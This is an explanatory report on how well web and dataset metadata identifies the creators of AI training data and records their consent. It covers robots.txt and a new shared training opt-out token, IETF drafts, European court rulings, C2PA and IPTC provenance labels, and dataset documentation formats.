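None of this identifies a maker. Lee and colleagues had to treat whoever embeds a picture on a page as its owner, because real ownership is hard to trace on the web.

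### Author tags on web pages

There is no comparable audit for text, and the available surveys of web pages stop short of counting bylines.

Web Data Commons, a project at the University of Mannheim, extracts structured data from Common Crawl's archive. This is code that labels a page's contents for search engines, for example as a product, a price or an author. Brinkmann (2025) reported that 51.25% of the 2.4 billion pages in the October 2024 crawl contained structured data, up from 5.7% in 2010. Some of the growth is in product listings and local business details, so 51.25% is a loose upper limit on the share of pages that name an author in structured data.

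Web Data Commons could probably narrow this down for news. When Sulaiman (2026, *Request*) asked for the markup on news articles, Chris Bizer of the project replied that the team had not extracted it for the 2024 release and lacked the capacity to do so now.

*Structured data* (2024), part of the Web Almanac's yearly report on the state of the web, found that 41% of pages used JSON-LD, the format that Google prefers. Only 1.40% of pages were labelled as a blog post in JSON-LD, and 0.18% as an article. Another 1.77% were labelled as articles in Microdata, an older format. These shares are small because the crawl consists largely of sites' home pages, where bylines are rare. They are a poor guide to a training corpus, which consists mostly of inner pages.

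Counts of author tags exist, but without the totals needed to calculate what share of web pages have them. Search Engine Journal reports 925,000 cases in 2024 data in which an article's code linked it to a person as its author, and 217,000 for blog posts. It does not give the number of articles without such a link.

Since June 2026 Google and the Schema.org community, which maintains the most common vocabulary for these labels, have published monthly usage figures. The "author" property appears on more than 10 million domains, according to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026). The figures come only in broad ranges, and *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) explains that they count domains, so a newspaper that names the writer of every story counts the same as a plumber's website with one signed post. Reviews can have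 authors too, so some of the domains may be shops that name their customers.

*How the Top 50 US News Sites Handle Their Own JSON-LD* lists author markup on 48 of the 50 largest US news sites. The survey counts sites, not articles, and is less careful than the other sources cited here. If it is even roughly right, large news sites name their writers in machine-readable form far more often than news photographs include their photographers' names. The share for the rest of the web is unknown.

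Any count of author tags also includes the wrong names that publishing software fills in automatically.

### How well software can find a byline

It is hard to say how often a program finds the right byline on a page with no author tag. The public benchmark from Zyte, a web-scraping company, scores article extractors on the body text alone, so a program can score well and still return the wrong name.

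The share of extracted names that are correct depends on how many pages have a byline. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pages name their writer, and a program correctly finds 270 of them. If it also returns a wrong name for one in ten of the other 700 pages, perhaps that of a person quoted in the text, 70 of its 340 names will be wrong. About a fifth of the names in the dataset would then be wrong, even though the program finds 90% of real bylines. These numbers are invented, but the watermark detectors failed in much the same way.

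An auditor could answer the question with fairly little work by reading the bylines on a few hundred pages from a corpus such as FineWeb and comparing them with the program's output. Around 400 pages would be enough to estimate the share with a byline to within five percentage points.

### Licences on text datasets

The best-known measurement of missing information in text data is about licences. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly the kind that developers use to fine-tune a model after its main training. The group used papers and code repositories to find the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared it with the one listed on popular hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences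 they did list were wrong.

By going back to the original sources, the group cut the share of datasets with no known licence from 72% to about 30%. This took experts a good deal of manual work on datasets that mostly had papers, project pages and identifiable creators, which a scraped forum post lacks.

Even a perfect record of dataset licences would give little information about authors, because a dataset's licence normally comes from the people who compiled it. Suppose a university team gathers 50,000 restaurant reviews and releases them under a Creative Commons licence. The team can license its own contribution, such as the selection and the labels, but the reviews still belong to whoever wrote them or acquired the rights. Even if the hosting site displayed the team's licence correctly, that licence would not identify the reviewers.

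The audit is relevant here mainly because it measures how much information is lost when people copy it. Dataset creators are easy to find and usually want credit, yet the labels were still mostly missing or wrong. The names of individual authors have probably fared no better.

### Sound and video

Research on audio is newer and has focused on what the datasets contain. *Sound Check*, a 2024 audit by a group that included several of the CommonPool team, reviewed hundreds of audio datasets and examined seven prominent ones in detail. It found significant amounts of copyrighted work. The group also built a search tool so that artists could check whether they were in the data, but it helps artists only if someone recorded their names or the titles of their works.

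The Data Provenance Initiative extended its licence work to sound and video later that year, in an audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Since 2019, web crawls, synthetic data and social media platforms such as YouTube had overtaken every other source. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source material in widely used datasets was barred from commercial use. Restrictions were evidently lost as datasets were built from one another. The audit did not count how many recordings named a performer, composer or film-maker.

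Whether an audio dataset names artists depends mostly on why somebody built it. The Free Music Archive dataset, which researchers use to train programs to recognise genres, has 106,574 tracks with details of 16,341 artists, because it came from a library that asked musicians for this information. AudioSet identifies its clips only by YouTube IDs and times.

A dataset can name someone in every recording without naming the maker. The first version of VoxCeleb, a popular dataset for recognising voices, contains more than 100,000 clips of speech by 1,251 celebrities, taken from YouTube videos, and identifies the speaker in every clip. A simple count of clips with names would therefore give 100%, but the person speaking in an interview seldom owns the recording, which usually belongs to a broadcaster or production company.

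Commercial music has the best authorship records because royalties depend on them. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' royalties from US streaming services, has to match each recording to the song on it and to the song's owners. It has reported matching roughly 90% of royalties. The share of recordings it can match is probably lower, because a small number of hits earn most of the money. Labels and distributors also deliver these recordings to streaming services with an identifier and an artist's name attached, while a live version that a fan uploads to a video site comes with much less metadata.

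### A name, the right name, and someone to ask

The share of works with a name attached is the only one of these three quantities anyone has measured on a large scale, and the measurements are partial and cover only pictures. About 7% of news photographs have a name in the creator field. The figures for CommonPool cover copyright claims and watermarks, either of which may lack a name.

Nobody knows how many of the names are right. Metawatch scores a creator field that contains only "AP" as highly as one with the photographer's name. In GDELT's 2016 sample, a common image-processing library had written "CREATOR: gd-jpeg" into the comment field of about 333,000 pictures, a quarter of the total, so a program that searched for the word "creator" would have credited them all to that library. Checking a name requires tracing the work independently, as the Data Provenance Initiative did for licences,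 and nobody has done this for a random sample of scraped works.

Permission depends on the third quantity, the share of works whose rightsholder a developer could reach. The closest evidence for pictures is that 1.2% of those in Metawatch's July crawl had a web address for the licensor. For music, it is the 90% match rate, which covers only part of the market.

The share of works whose rightsholders can be reached may be as large as the share that name their maker, or larger. A photograph with no metadata may be easy to trace if it also appears in an agency's online catalogue, and an unsigned newspaper article still has a publisher that can be contacted. A signed blog post may lead only to a dead email address. Low figures for embedded names therefore do not prove that most rightsholders are out of reach, but they do mean that a developer who wants to reach them has to start from something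 other than the name in the file.

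## Opt-outs set by websites

Website opt-outs rely on web addresses, which scraped copies usually have even when no one's name is attached. A site's operator publishes one set of rules, and a crawler can follow them without knowing who made anything on the site. But the operator may have no rights in the works published there.

### How robots.txt works

The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, mainly to stop crawlers from overloading servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in September 2022 as RFC 9309. The file is plain text at the top level of a site, for example at magazine.example/robots.txt. A compliant crawler reads it before requesting anything else.

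```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-photos/
```

A robots.txt file groups its rules by crawler, and the group marked with an asterisk covers every crawler without a group of its own. For example, a magazine might close /drafts/ in the general group and add a group for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Every path on a site starts with a slash, so "Disallow: /" in that group closes the whole site to GPTBot. If the group also allows the folder of press photos, GPTBot may still fetch them, because the rule with the longer path applies when two rules cover the same page. A crawler with its own group ignores the general one, so if the magazine added a group for Google's search crawler that closed only /archive/, that crawler could then read /drafts/.

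Each robots.txt file covers a single host name. When a page at magazine.example displays a picture stored at a cloud company's address, a crawler that fetches the picture should follow the cloud company's file. A photographer can therefore block GPTBot from a portfolio site but leave the pictures open to it, if they are stored under another host name.

Nothing in the robots.txt protocol forces a crawler to comply. *aipref update*, a technical post on the IETF's current work, calls the file "little more than a polite request". Its author expects reputation to keep AI companies in line, because a company that ignored the file would push sites to block crawlers by network address, which would hurt its competitors too. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested compliance for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, first released in late 2024, and found that most of the large companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt,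 with the clear exception of ByteDance's Bytespider.

Some names in robots.txt, such as Google-Extended, do not belong to a crawler. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Google-Extended* that sites use it to tell Google whether it may train Gemini models on the pages its ordinary crawlers collect and use those pages to ground Gemini's answers. Google-Extended does not affect the AI answers in Google Search.

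### What "Consent in Crisis" measured

The best-known study of these rules is *Consent in Crisis*, which the Data Provenance Initiative published in July 2024. The group examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to the training corpora C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb. It used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service to trace the restrictions from 2016 to April 2024, and weighted the sites by how much text they had contributed.

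Restrictions rose steeply after mid-2023, when OpenAI published GPTBot's name and site operators could block it. Within about a year, robots.txt rules restricted at least 5% of all text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its largest and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4. Sites also barred OpenAI's crawlers much more often than other developers' crawlers, and many had a robots.txt file that did not match their own terms.

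The gap between 5% and 45% matters because many of the sites that objected did so only in their written terms, which even a crawler that fully obeys robots.txt does not check.

These figures describe the web of early 2024, and later measurements cover different material. For example, the audit of CommonPool found that robots.txt files completely barred GPTBot from nearly half of the images for which the authors could classify those files.

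### One token for four companies

Blocking crawlers by name means that an operator has to learn of each new one and add it to the file. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said that they would honour a single shared instruction against training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the specification to the IETF the same day and said that Anthropic had begun to implement it. The magazine could use it like this:

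```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-photos/
```

Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* adds no new commands or grammar to robots.txt. It uses an ordinary robots.txt group, but the name in the group refers to a purpose instead of a crawler. "Disallow" expresses a preference against training on the pages it covers, and "Allow" expresses a preference in favour. Keeping the existing commands is practical because Google's software discards lines that it does not recognise, according to Sasson's *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026).

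Sasson notes that a group for all crawlers (the asterisk) never matches the new name. A site that already blocks every crawler must therefore still add the new group to state a preference about training.

None of the companies had put the token into effect at the start of November. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives their plans:

| Company | When it will honour the token |
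|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has started |

The token's meaning will vary somewhat between companies. Google will apply it to the grounding of Gemini's answers as well as to training. OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls alongside it, according to OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out, so sites that rely on them will lose their opt-out with Microsoft unless they act. Other developers can ignore the token, though OpenAI has encouraged them to adopt it.

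### Where the IETF stands

Kelley's document is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which has no formal standing, so the token is not an IETF standard. The draft will expire on 3 May 2027 unless someone renews it or the IETF takes it further.

The IETF has had a working group on AI preferences, AIPREF, for nearly two years. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes its progress as of early November. The group has adopted two drafts, meaning that participants roughly agreed to pursue them. One defines the categories of use about which a site can state a preference. The group has almost settled the "AI training" category and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of "search", but it is still arguing over uses such as grounding, where a finished model draws on a page to answer a question.

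The other draft covers how to attach a preference to content. Its August version, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), lets a website add the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt and send the same statement with each file it delivers. Kelley's token does part of the same job, with the advantage that many existing crawlers could read it immediately. The group had not yet considered the token when Cooper wrote. Cooper expects that adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could make it the usual method whatever the IETF decides.

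The group has also debated competition law. On 25 November its chairs told participants that they would treat sustained antitrust arguments as out of scope and disruptive (Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*).

Both the token and the working group's drafts leave open who should make the choice. Kelley's draft assigns it to the "service operator". *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), an earlier version of the working group's vocabulary, used "declaring party" for whoever expresses a preference about a file, without requiring that party to own any rights in it.

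### The creator who does not run the site

A site-level signal has the advantage of working for anonymous material. If a forum blocks training, the block covers every post, including those by people who used pseudonyms or have since died. Writers don't have to register or prove authorship, and the developer doesn't have to look for them.

A site-wide rule that blocks crawlers also covers the posts of members who would have agreed to their collection. A platform may block crawlers because it wants to sell its users' posts to developers, or leave its pages open because it wants the traffic. In both cases a developer sees only the platform's decision.

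Few artists decide for themselves whether their websites block AI crawlers. Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that nearly all wanted a way to deter AI crawlers, but about six in ten had never heard of robots.txt. Many could not have used it anyway, because more than three quarters of the artists' websites in the study were on third-party hosting services, most of which did not let customers edit the file. Squarespace, a website builder, offered a switch for blocking AI crawlers, but only about 17% of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. The survey reached artists who were already concerned about AI, so awareness is probably lower among other people who post pictures.

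Platforms could pass on their users' individual choices, but robots.txt is a poor tool for this. RFC 9309 requires crawlers to read at least the first 500 kibibytes (512,000 bytes) of the file. A line such as "Disallow: /users/anna-photos/" takes up 30 bytes, so that portion has room for about 17,000 users, while large platforms have many millions. The working group's other method would scale better, because a server could attach "train-ai=n" to each picture whose uploader had asked for it. But the uploader may still be the wrong person, as with the chess champion's portrait, where the platform would pass on the wishes of the fan who posted the scan.

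### Copies on other sites

An artist who controls a website can close only that website. Suppose an illustrator's own site always blocks training, and five other sites have reposted one of the pictures. Suppose also that each of the five blocks training with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that every copy is behind a block is

1 × 0.6⁵ = 0.078, or about 8%.

The illustrator's own perfect record only multiplies the chance of complete protection by 1. At least one copy is open in 92% of cases, and on average two of the five are open. For an even chance of complete protection, each host would have to block with a probability of 0.5^(1/5), or about 87%.

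| Reposts | Chance that all of them block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

The 0.6 is invented, and hosts' decisions are not fully independent. If all five reposts were on the same platform, one decision would cover them all, and the chance would be 60%. Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. A developer may also never crawl a copy that is open to collection.

### Opt-outs that come after the crawl

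A crawler follows the robots.txt file in place on the day it visits. If a newspaper adds a block in 2024, the block doesn't affect the copies Common Crawl made in 2019, or C4, which Google built from one of that year's crawls. This is probably why CommonPool contains pictures from sites that now bar Common Crawl's crawler.

Until August 2023 a site could not block GPTBot by name, because OpenAI had not announced it. A site could block all crawlers, but it would then disappear from search engines. The shared token likewise will not cover pages crawled before a site adopts it, since Microsoft has said it will apply the preference as it crawls.

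A site's owner also cannot easily check whether a preference had any effect. If a site bars a crawler from fetching its pages, the owner can check the server's logs for visits from that crawler. The AIPREF preferences concern what a company does with a page after fetching it, which leaves no trace on the server. *aipref update* concludes that sites have to trust the AI companies. It also lists reasons a company might properly override a preference, such as accessibility, research or the detection of illegal content.

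Website opt-outs also need someone to maintain the site. An abandoned blog may remain online for years after its author has lost the password or died, and under an opt-out rule it stays available for training.

### What courts have required

Three cases show how European courts may treat these signals. In the first, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset. In 2021 LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from a picture agency's site, to check that the picture matched its description. The agency's terms of use banned automated programs from the site, but only in ordinary English.

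The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It applied the exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of, so it did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation. It suggested in passing that they might be. It thought Kneschke could rely on the agency's reservation without making one himself, and that terms in plain language might count as machine-readable if current AI could understand them.

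The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general exception for text and data mining also covered LAION's copying. It was stricter about machine-readability, requiring a reservation to be in a form that software could process automatically at the time of the copying. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this with the agency's terms in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

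This reasoning depends on the date of the crawl, because language models can now interpret a page of terms with little difficulty. The same sentence might count as machine-readable for a crawl in 2026. If so, developers would have to take account of many of the objections that *Consent in Crisis* found only in terms of service.

The facts of the Hamburg case also favoured the photographer, Kneschke, because the agency offered the picture with his agreement. Article 4(3) refers to reservations by rightsholders, so it is doubtful whether a platform with no rights in a fan's scan makes a legal reservation by blocking GPTBot. A developer that obeys robots.txt will nonetheless treat the block as one.

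An opt-out that names individual crawlers can fail to cover the others. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court heard a claim by the publisher DPG Media against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. DPG Media's robots.txt file barred certain AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, but did not name HowardsHome's crawler, and the court did not accept the file as a reservation of rights against HowardsHome. A robots.txt token that names a purpose rather than a crawler avoids this problem, at least for training.

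In the third case, Like Company's suit against Google, the site's operator is also the rightsholder, because it relies on the EU's special right for press publishers and claims no copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). A site-level opt-out suits such a publisher well. Advocate General Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who make articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to reuse them.

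The exception that Szpunar would apply to training requires lawful access. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, this requirement rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers). It would probably not help the agency whose portrait a fan has posted on an ordinary image-sharing site, because such a site is not obviously illegal.

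### The industry's case and the rightsholders' reply

AI companies favour site-level signals because they take little effort to apply and already work at the scale of the web. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* cites years of publisher controls built on open standards such as robots.txt. OpenAI says the shared token will save website operators from keeping separate rules for every provider. A crawler can check one small file and apply it to millions of pages, whereas a scheme that depended on authors' names would fail for most pictures on the web.

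Rightsholders object to opt-outs both in principle and on practical grounds. In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office agreed with the objection in principle, finding an opt-out inconsistent with the basic rule that using a protected work requires consent. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, set out the practical objections in a 2024 essay on the "insurmountable problems" of opt-outs. He argued that opt-outs miss copies on sites the creator does not control, that most people never learn they can opt out, and that the work of opting out falls hardest on those with the least time for it.

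The first point follows from how robots.txt works, and the artists' survey supports the second. The industry's case is strongest for a newspaper that publishes its own staff's work on its own domain. The token would save such a publisher real effort, though Cooper points out that publishers can't use it to allow search while refusing training. The token does much less for an illustrator whose pictures circulate on other people's sites.

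Having unauthorised copies taken down helps with future crawls, but the creator has to find each copy and write to each host. An illustrator with 200 pictures, each reposted five times, would have 1,000 copies to find. If four in ten hosts allowed training, about 400 of those copies would be open to crawlers until they were taken down.

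## Provenance labels in files and records for datasets

A label inside an image file is part of every exact copy, so it can reach sites whose robots.txt the illustrator cannot edit. Two such labels exist for AI training. The IPTC data-mining field is a line of plain text among a photograph's other metadata. The training assertion is part of Content Credentials, which are signed labels. None of the eight platforms in The Washington Post's test kept Content Credentials. IPTC (2025) advises publishers to use both the field and the assertion.

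### The data-mining field

IPTC developed the data-mining field with the PLUS Coalition, which standardises licensing terms for pictures, and added it to its photo standard in 2023. The field takes one of a fixed list of values, some of which allow mining. One value is "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training", and *Initiative profile*, a page in an online catalogue of data-licensing tools, gives the single command that writes it into a video. An agency can set the field for each picture, and IPTC points out that the preference then stays with the picture when it goes to the agency's customers.

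The data-mining permission field in an image file is unsigned, so a developer can't tell who filled it in. A fan who scans a chess champion's portrait could mark the scan as open to mining, and nothing in the file would show that the fan didn't own the rights. A false refusal does little harm, because a developer who obeys it loses one picture, but a false permission may lead the developer to override the real owner's objection. The field is therefore adequate for recording refusals but is weak evidence of consent.

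### Inside a C2PA manifest

Content Credentials follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signed package inside the file is called a manifest. Suppose the picture agency exports the champion's portrait from editing software that supports the specification. The software takes four steps:

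1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. The first must record that the software created the picture or opened an existing one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*. Others may list crops, colour changes or the use of AI.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if the data changes, and stores the hash as another assertion. This binds the manifest to the file.
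3. It puts together a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's holder.

To check a file, a program recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. If someone has rewritten an assertion or altered the image, one of these steps fails.

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the specification claims only that a program can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The hash skips an "exclusion range", so changes there go unnoticed. Some gap is unavoidable because the manifest sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. But the paper recommends that the check cover ordinary metadata too, which implies that in some files a person could replace the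 photographer's name in the old creator field and leave the credential valid. If the paper is right, IPTC (2026) overstates the protection when it tells publishers that any modification invalidates the signature.

Harmless changes can also invalidate a manifest. In the July run of Metawatch, 15 pictures had a manifest. One no longer matched its hash, a fault that IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) usually attributes to a content delivery network re-saving the file. Another had an expired certificate.

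### Signing with a name

The signature in step 4 belongs to the editing software. C2PA now lets only tools sign manifests, so the core manifest records how a file was made but not who made it. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate body, defines an identity assertion for recording who made the file, which the publisher signs with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers that every compliant checking program has to support.

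A certificate for signing provenance labels costs from several hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. A publisher must also sign every resized version of a picture and configure its servers to preserve the metadata. As of July 2026, IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for the set-up it recommends. These requirements are manageable for a news agency but probably not for a freelance illustrator.

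Individual creators can instead go through an aggregator, a service that checks the accounts a creator already has and vouches for them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* lists questions the group had not yet settled, including whether an aggregator must use public identifiers or may use an internal one. The answer matters to creators who want to sign their work without publishing their names.

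These signatures confirm who signed but not whether the signer has the rights. If the fan exports the scan from a compliant app, the scan receives a valid manifest, and the fan could add a valid identity assertion as well. Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 companies in Germany's digital industry, raises this objection in *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026). The problem is worst when one picture contains others, as a magazine page does. Bitkom is right, but bylines and copyright notices have the same defect, and nobody has to back those with a certificate. A signature at least lets a developer identify who made the claim.

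### The training assertion

Signers state their wishes about AI in another CAWG assertion, the *Training and Data Mining Assertion*. It has separate entries for data mining, AI training, generative AI training and inference (a finished model's use of the file). For each entry, the signer chooses "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". A "constrained" entry can include an explanatory note in free text, which a simple crawler cannot apply.

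CAWG's assertion has replaced a similar one that C2PA's specification used to contain under other labels. A crawler that looks only for the old labels will miss refusals recorded under the new ones.

| Label | Who fills it in | What a valid label proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPTC data-mining field | Anyone with the file | That the text is there | Who wrote it, and when |
| C2PA manifest | The software or camera | That this tool issued these statements, and that the parts covered by the hash are unchanged | Who made the picture |
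| CAWG identity assertion | A publisher or creator | That the certificate's holder put its name to the file | Whether the holder owns the work |
| CAWG training assertion | Whoever signs the file | That the preference was there at signing | Whether the signer was entitled to decide |

If a dataset contains both the agency's original and the fan's scan, and their labels carry opposite preferences, both labels can pass every check. The developer has to look outside the files to find out whose preference counts.

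### How many pictures have a label

In November 2026, 0.54% of the news photographs in Metawatch had a C2PA manifest, up from 0.22% in July. Of the 15 manifests in July, OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. No newspaper or picture agency had signed any. IPTC's four came from its own website, which is in the sample.

The training assertion is even rarer. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* found it at only one of 502 publishers, IPTC itself. Bitkom had put the total at fewer than 50 signed images in January and called adoption "statistically non-existent". Bitkom gave no source, but IPTC's count also suggests very low adoption, and IPTC has no motive to understate the use of standards it promotes. Both figures may miss picture libraries and portfolio sites, which nobody has surveyed.

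News publishers object to AI training mainly through robots.txt rather than through labels in their files. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that about 38% of publishers block GPTBot this way and 41% block Common Crawl's crawler. The data-mining metadata field is present in 0.7% of pictures. A developer who read only the labels in files would conclude that almost no one objected.

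### What a missing label means

A manifest is "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", in the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The same holds for an opt-out label, and some invented numbers show how little a developer learns from not finding one. Suppose that 60% of owners object to training, that 5% of those who object label their files, and that one label in ten survives on the web. A visible refusal then appears on 0.5% of the pictures whose owners object. Among pictures with no label, the share whose owners object is

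(0.60 × 0.995) ÷ (1 − 0.60 × 0.005) = 0.597 ÷ 0.997 ≈ 59.9%.

The missing label lowers the estimated chance that a picture's owner objects from 60% to 59.9%. If every objecting owner labelled their files and nine in ten labels survived, 13% of unlabelled pictures (0.06 ÷ 0.46) would still belong to someone who had refused.

IPTC hopes that readers will one day take missing credentials as a sign that a picture may not be trustworthy, but under an opt-out rule, missing credentials allow the picture into the training set.

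Platforms can strip provenance labels from files. To address this, C2PA allows "soft bindings" alongside the hash. These are either invisible watermarks or fingerprints computed from the picture and stored in a registry. If a platform deletes the manifest, a program can use the watermark or fingerprint to find the stored copy. IPTC says that soft bindings can survive cropping, rotation, colour changes and screenshots.

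However, recovery works only if the creator signed the picture and stored the manifest before the copies spread, which rules out almost everything now online. The developer must also look up each unlabelled picture, which takes far more work than reading a field in a file already on disk.

### The European list of opt-out protocols

Few creators attach provenance labels, so developers have little reason to read them, which in turn gives creators little reason to attach them. The European Commission could break this deadlock. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have promised to follow any protocol agreed through an EU-level process, but the protocol must be state of the art and "widely adopted by rightsholders".

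The Commission began that process with a consultation on seven protocols, which ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. Three depend on a registry: Spawning's Do Not Train registry, TDM.ai and the Open Rights Data Exchange. The other four attach the opt-out to a site or a file. Bitkom and Open Future assessed these four as follows.

| Protocol | Where the opt-out sits | Open Future | Bitkom |
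|---|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | Mainly a file on the publisher's site | Clear basis in EU law, little detail, limited uptake | Under 3% use, and all or nothing |
| C2PA training assertions | Inside the signed media file | Mature and well documented, but easy to strip | Negligible use, and a privacy cost |
| ai.txt | A file on the site | Apparently no longer maintained | Adds nothing to robots.txt |
| JPEG Trust | Inside JPEG images | No experience of it | Still in development |

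Open Future considers C2PA a useful part of a wider system, especially for media files that stay within managed distribution, but not enough by itself, because web pages change constantly and files lose their labels as they circulate. Bitkom objects on privacy grounds that compulsory signing could force creators to link personal identifiers to their works. The harm would be greatest for people who publish under a pseudonym for their own safety. It would be much smaller under a voluntary scheme, but creators who declined to sign would have no signed opt-out.

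TDMRep, the TDM Reservation Protocol, came from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and is not a formal W3C standard. A publisher places a file named tdmrep.json at a fixed address on its site. The file contains a value that reserves the publisher's rights and can include a link to its licensing terms. The publisher can also put the reservation in individual pages, e-books and PDFs.

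IPTC's */.well-known/tdmrep.json* reports that six of 502 news publishers had the file, four of them French. The W3C TDMRep Community Group (2025) names major trade and academic publishers, e-book distributors and newspapers among TDMRep's adopters, most of which a survey of news sites would miss. The group also maintains that the Code prevents AI providers from ignoring TDMRep. That claim is too strong while the list is unfinished, although a TDMRep reservation may still count legally under Article 4(3), and the Code expressly leaves rightsholders free to use other appropriate means.

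IPTC's data-mining field was not among the seven. After the Commission's first workshop, on 2 June 2026, the picture agencies' association CEPIC (2026) wrote to the Commission's AI Office that IPTC metadata should not count as a secondary or sector-specific standard. CEPIC argues that IPTC fields have carried rights information with pictures for more than 20 years and that agencies already work with them. This is a fair point about cost, since agencies would need no new certificates, but it doesn't address the loss of those fields on news sites, which IPTC's own surveys document.

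Performers' organisations worry that an agreed list of protocols would leave some out. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents them in Europe, warns against narrowing the Code's already limited obligations and wants signatories to respect every protocol that rightsholders use. That would be very hard for a developer, because IPTC's guidance to publishers now recommends thirteen separate techniques, which sometimes conflict.

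The technology industry would prefer no such list. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, de Champris (2026) argues that file-level metadata is easy to alter, routinely lost and unreliable about ownership. The byline names de Champris, but a tag in the page's code credits another writer. De Champris wants the Commission to leave the matter to the IETF, and complains that the Commission shut technology trade associations out of the workshops. The consultation's rules did exclude them, since they were not on its closed list of eligible groups. But AI developers could attend, and the Commission invited every developer that had signed the Code.

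The process is running late. The Commission had planned to reach general agreement at a second workshop and then publish the list. According to de Champris, participants of all kinds disagreed at the first workshop, and the Commission postponed the second. TDMRep and CAWG's assertion were getting the most attention at the start of September. In July IPTC still expected a final list in late 2026. On 19 October Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a separate EU consultation on copyright, still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs. The Commission does not appear to have published the list since. Once it does, it will review the list at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*.

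### Documentation for whole datasets

Dataset builders have their own documentation formats, and these mostly describe the collection instead of the works in it.

The datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the oldest of the three best-known formats. It is a questionnaire that a dataset's creators answer in prose. Its questions include how they collected the data, whether the people concerned consented, and whether third parties hold intellectual property rights that restrict the data's use. Creators of a web-scraped dataset who answered honestly would say that people had not consented, and that single answer would cover every picture.

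The industry group MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, in 2024. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, licence, creator and download locations, and describes the columns in its tables so that a program can load the data without custom code. The "creator" is whoever compiled the dataset. Croissant can also describe a column of photographers' names if the builder has included one, but the description is the same whether that column is full or nearly empty.

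The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024 for businesses that obtain data from one another. The standards come closest to a record of permission, with fields for the dataset's issuer, its original source if different, the collection method, the licence and the location of any consent documents. A hospital that supplies patient data can fill in the last field, but scraped pictures usually have no consent documents.

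| Format | Form | What it records about rights | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Answers in prose | Consent, and third parties' restrictions | Whole dataset |
| Croissant | Code that software can read | The dataset's licence and compiler | Whole dataset, plus a description of each column |
| Data Provenance Standards | Standard fields | Licence, source and location of consent documents | Whole dataset |

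### One record with no author

A builder who wanted to respect creators' wishes would need a record for each picture as well. None of the three formats prescribes one. For the fan's scan of the champion's portrait, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image address | img.photoshare.example/8f3a.jpg |
| Page address | photoshare.example/posts/1182 |
| Date collected | 14 March 2026 |
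| Caption | "The champion at home" |
| Hash of the file | b71c… |
| Data-mining field | None found |
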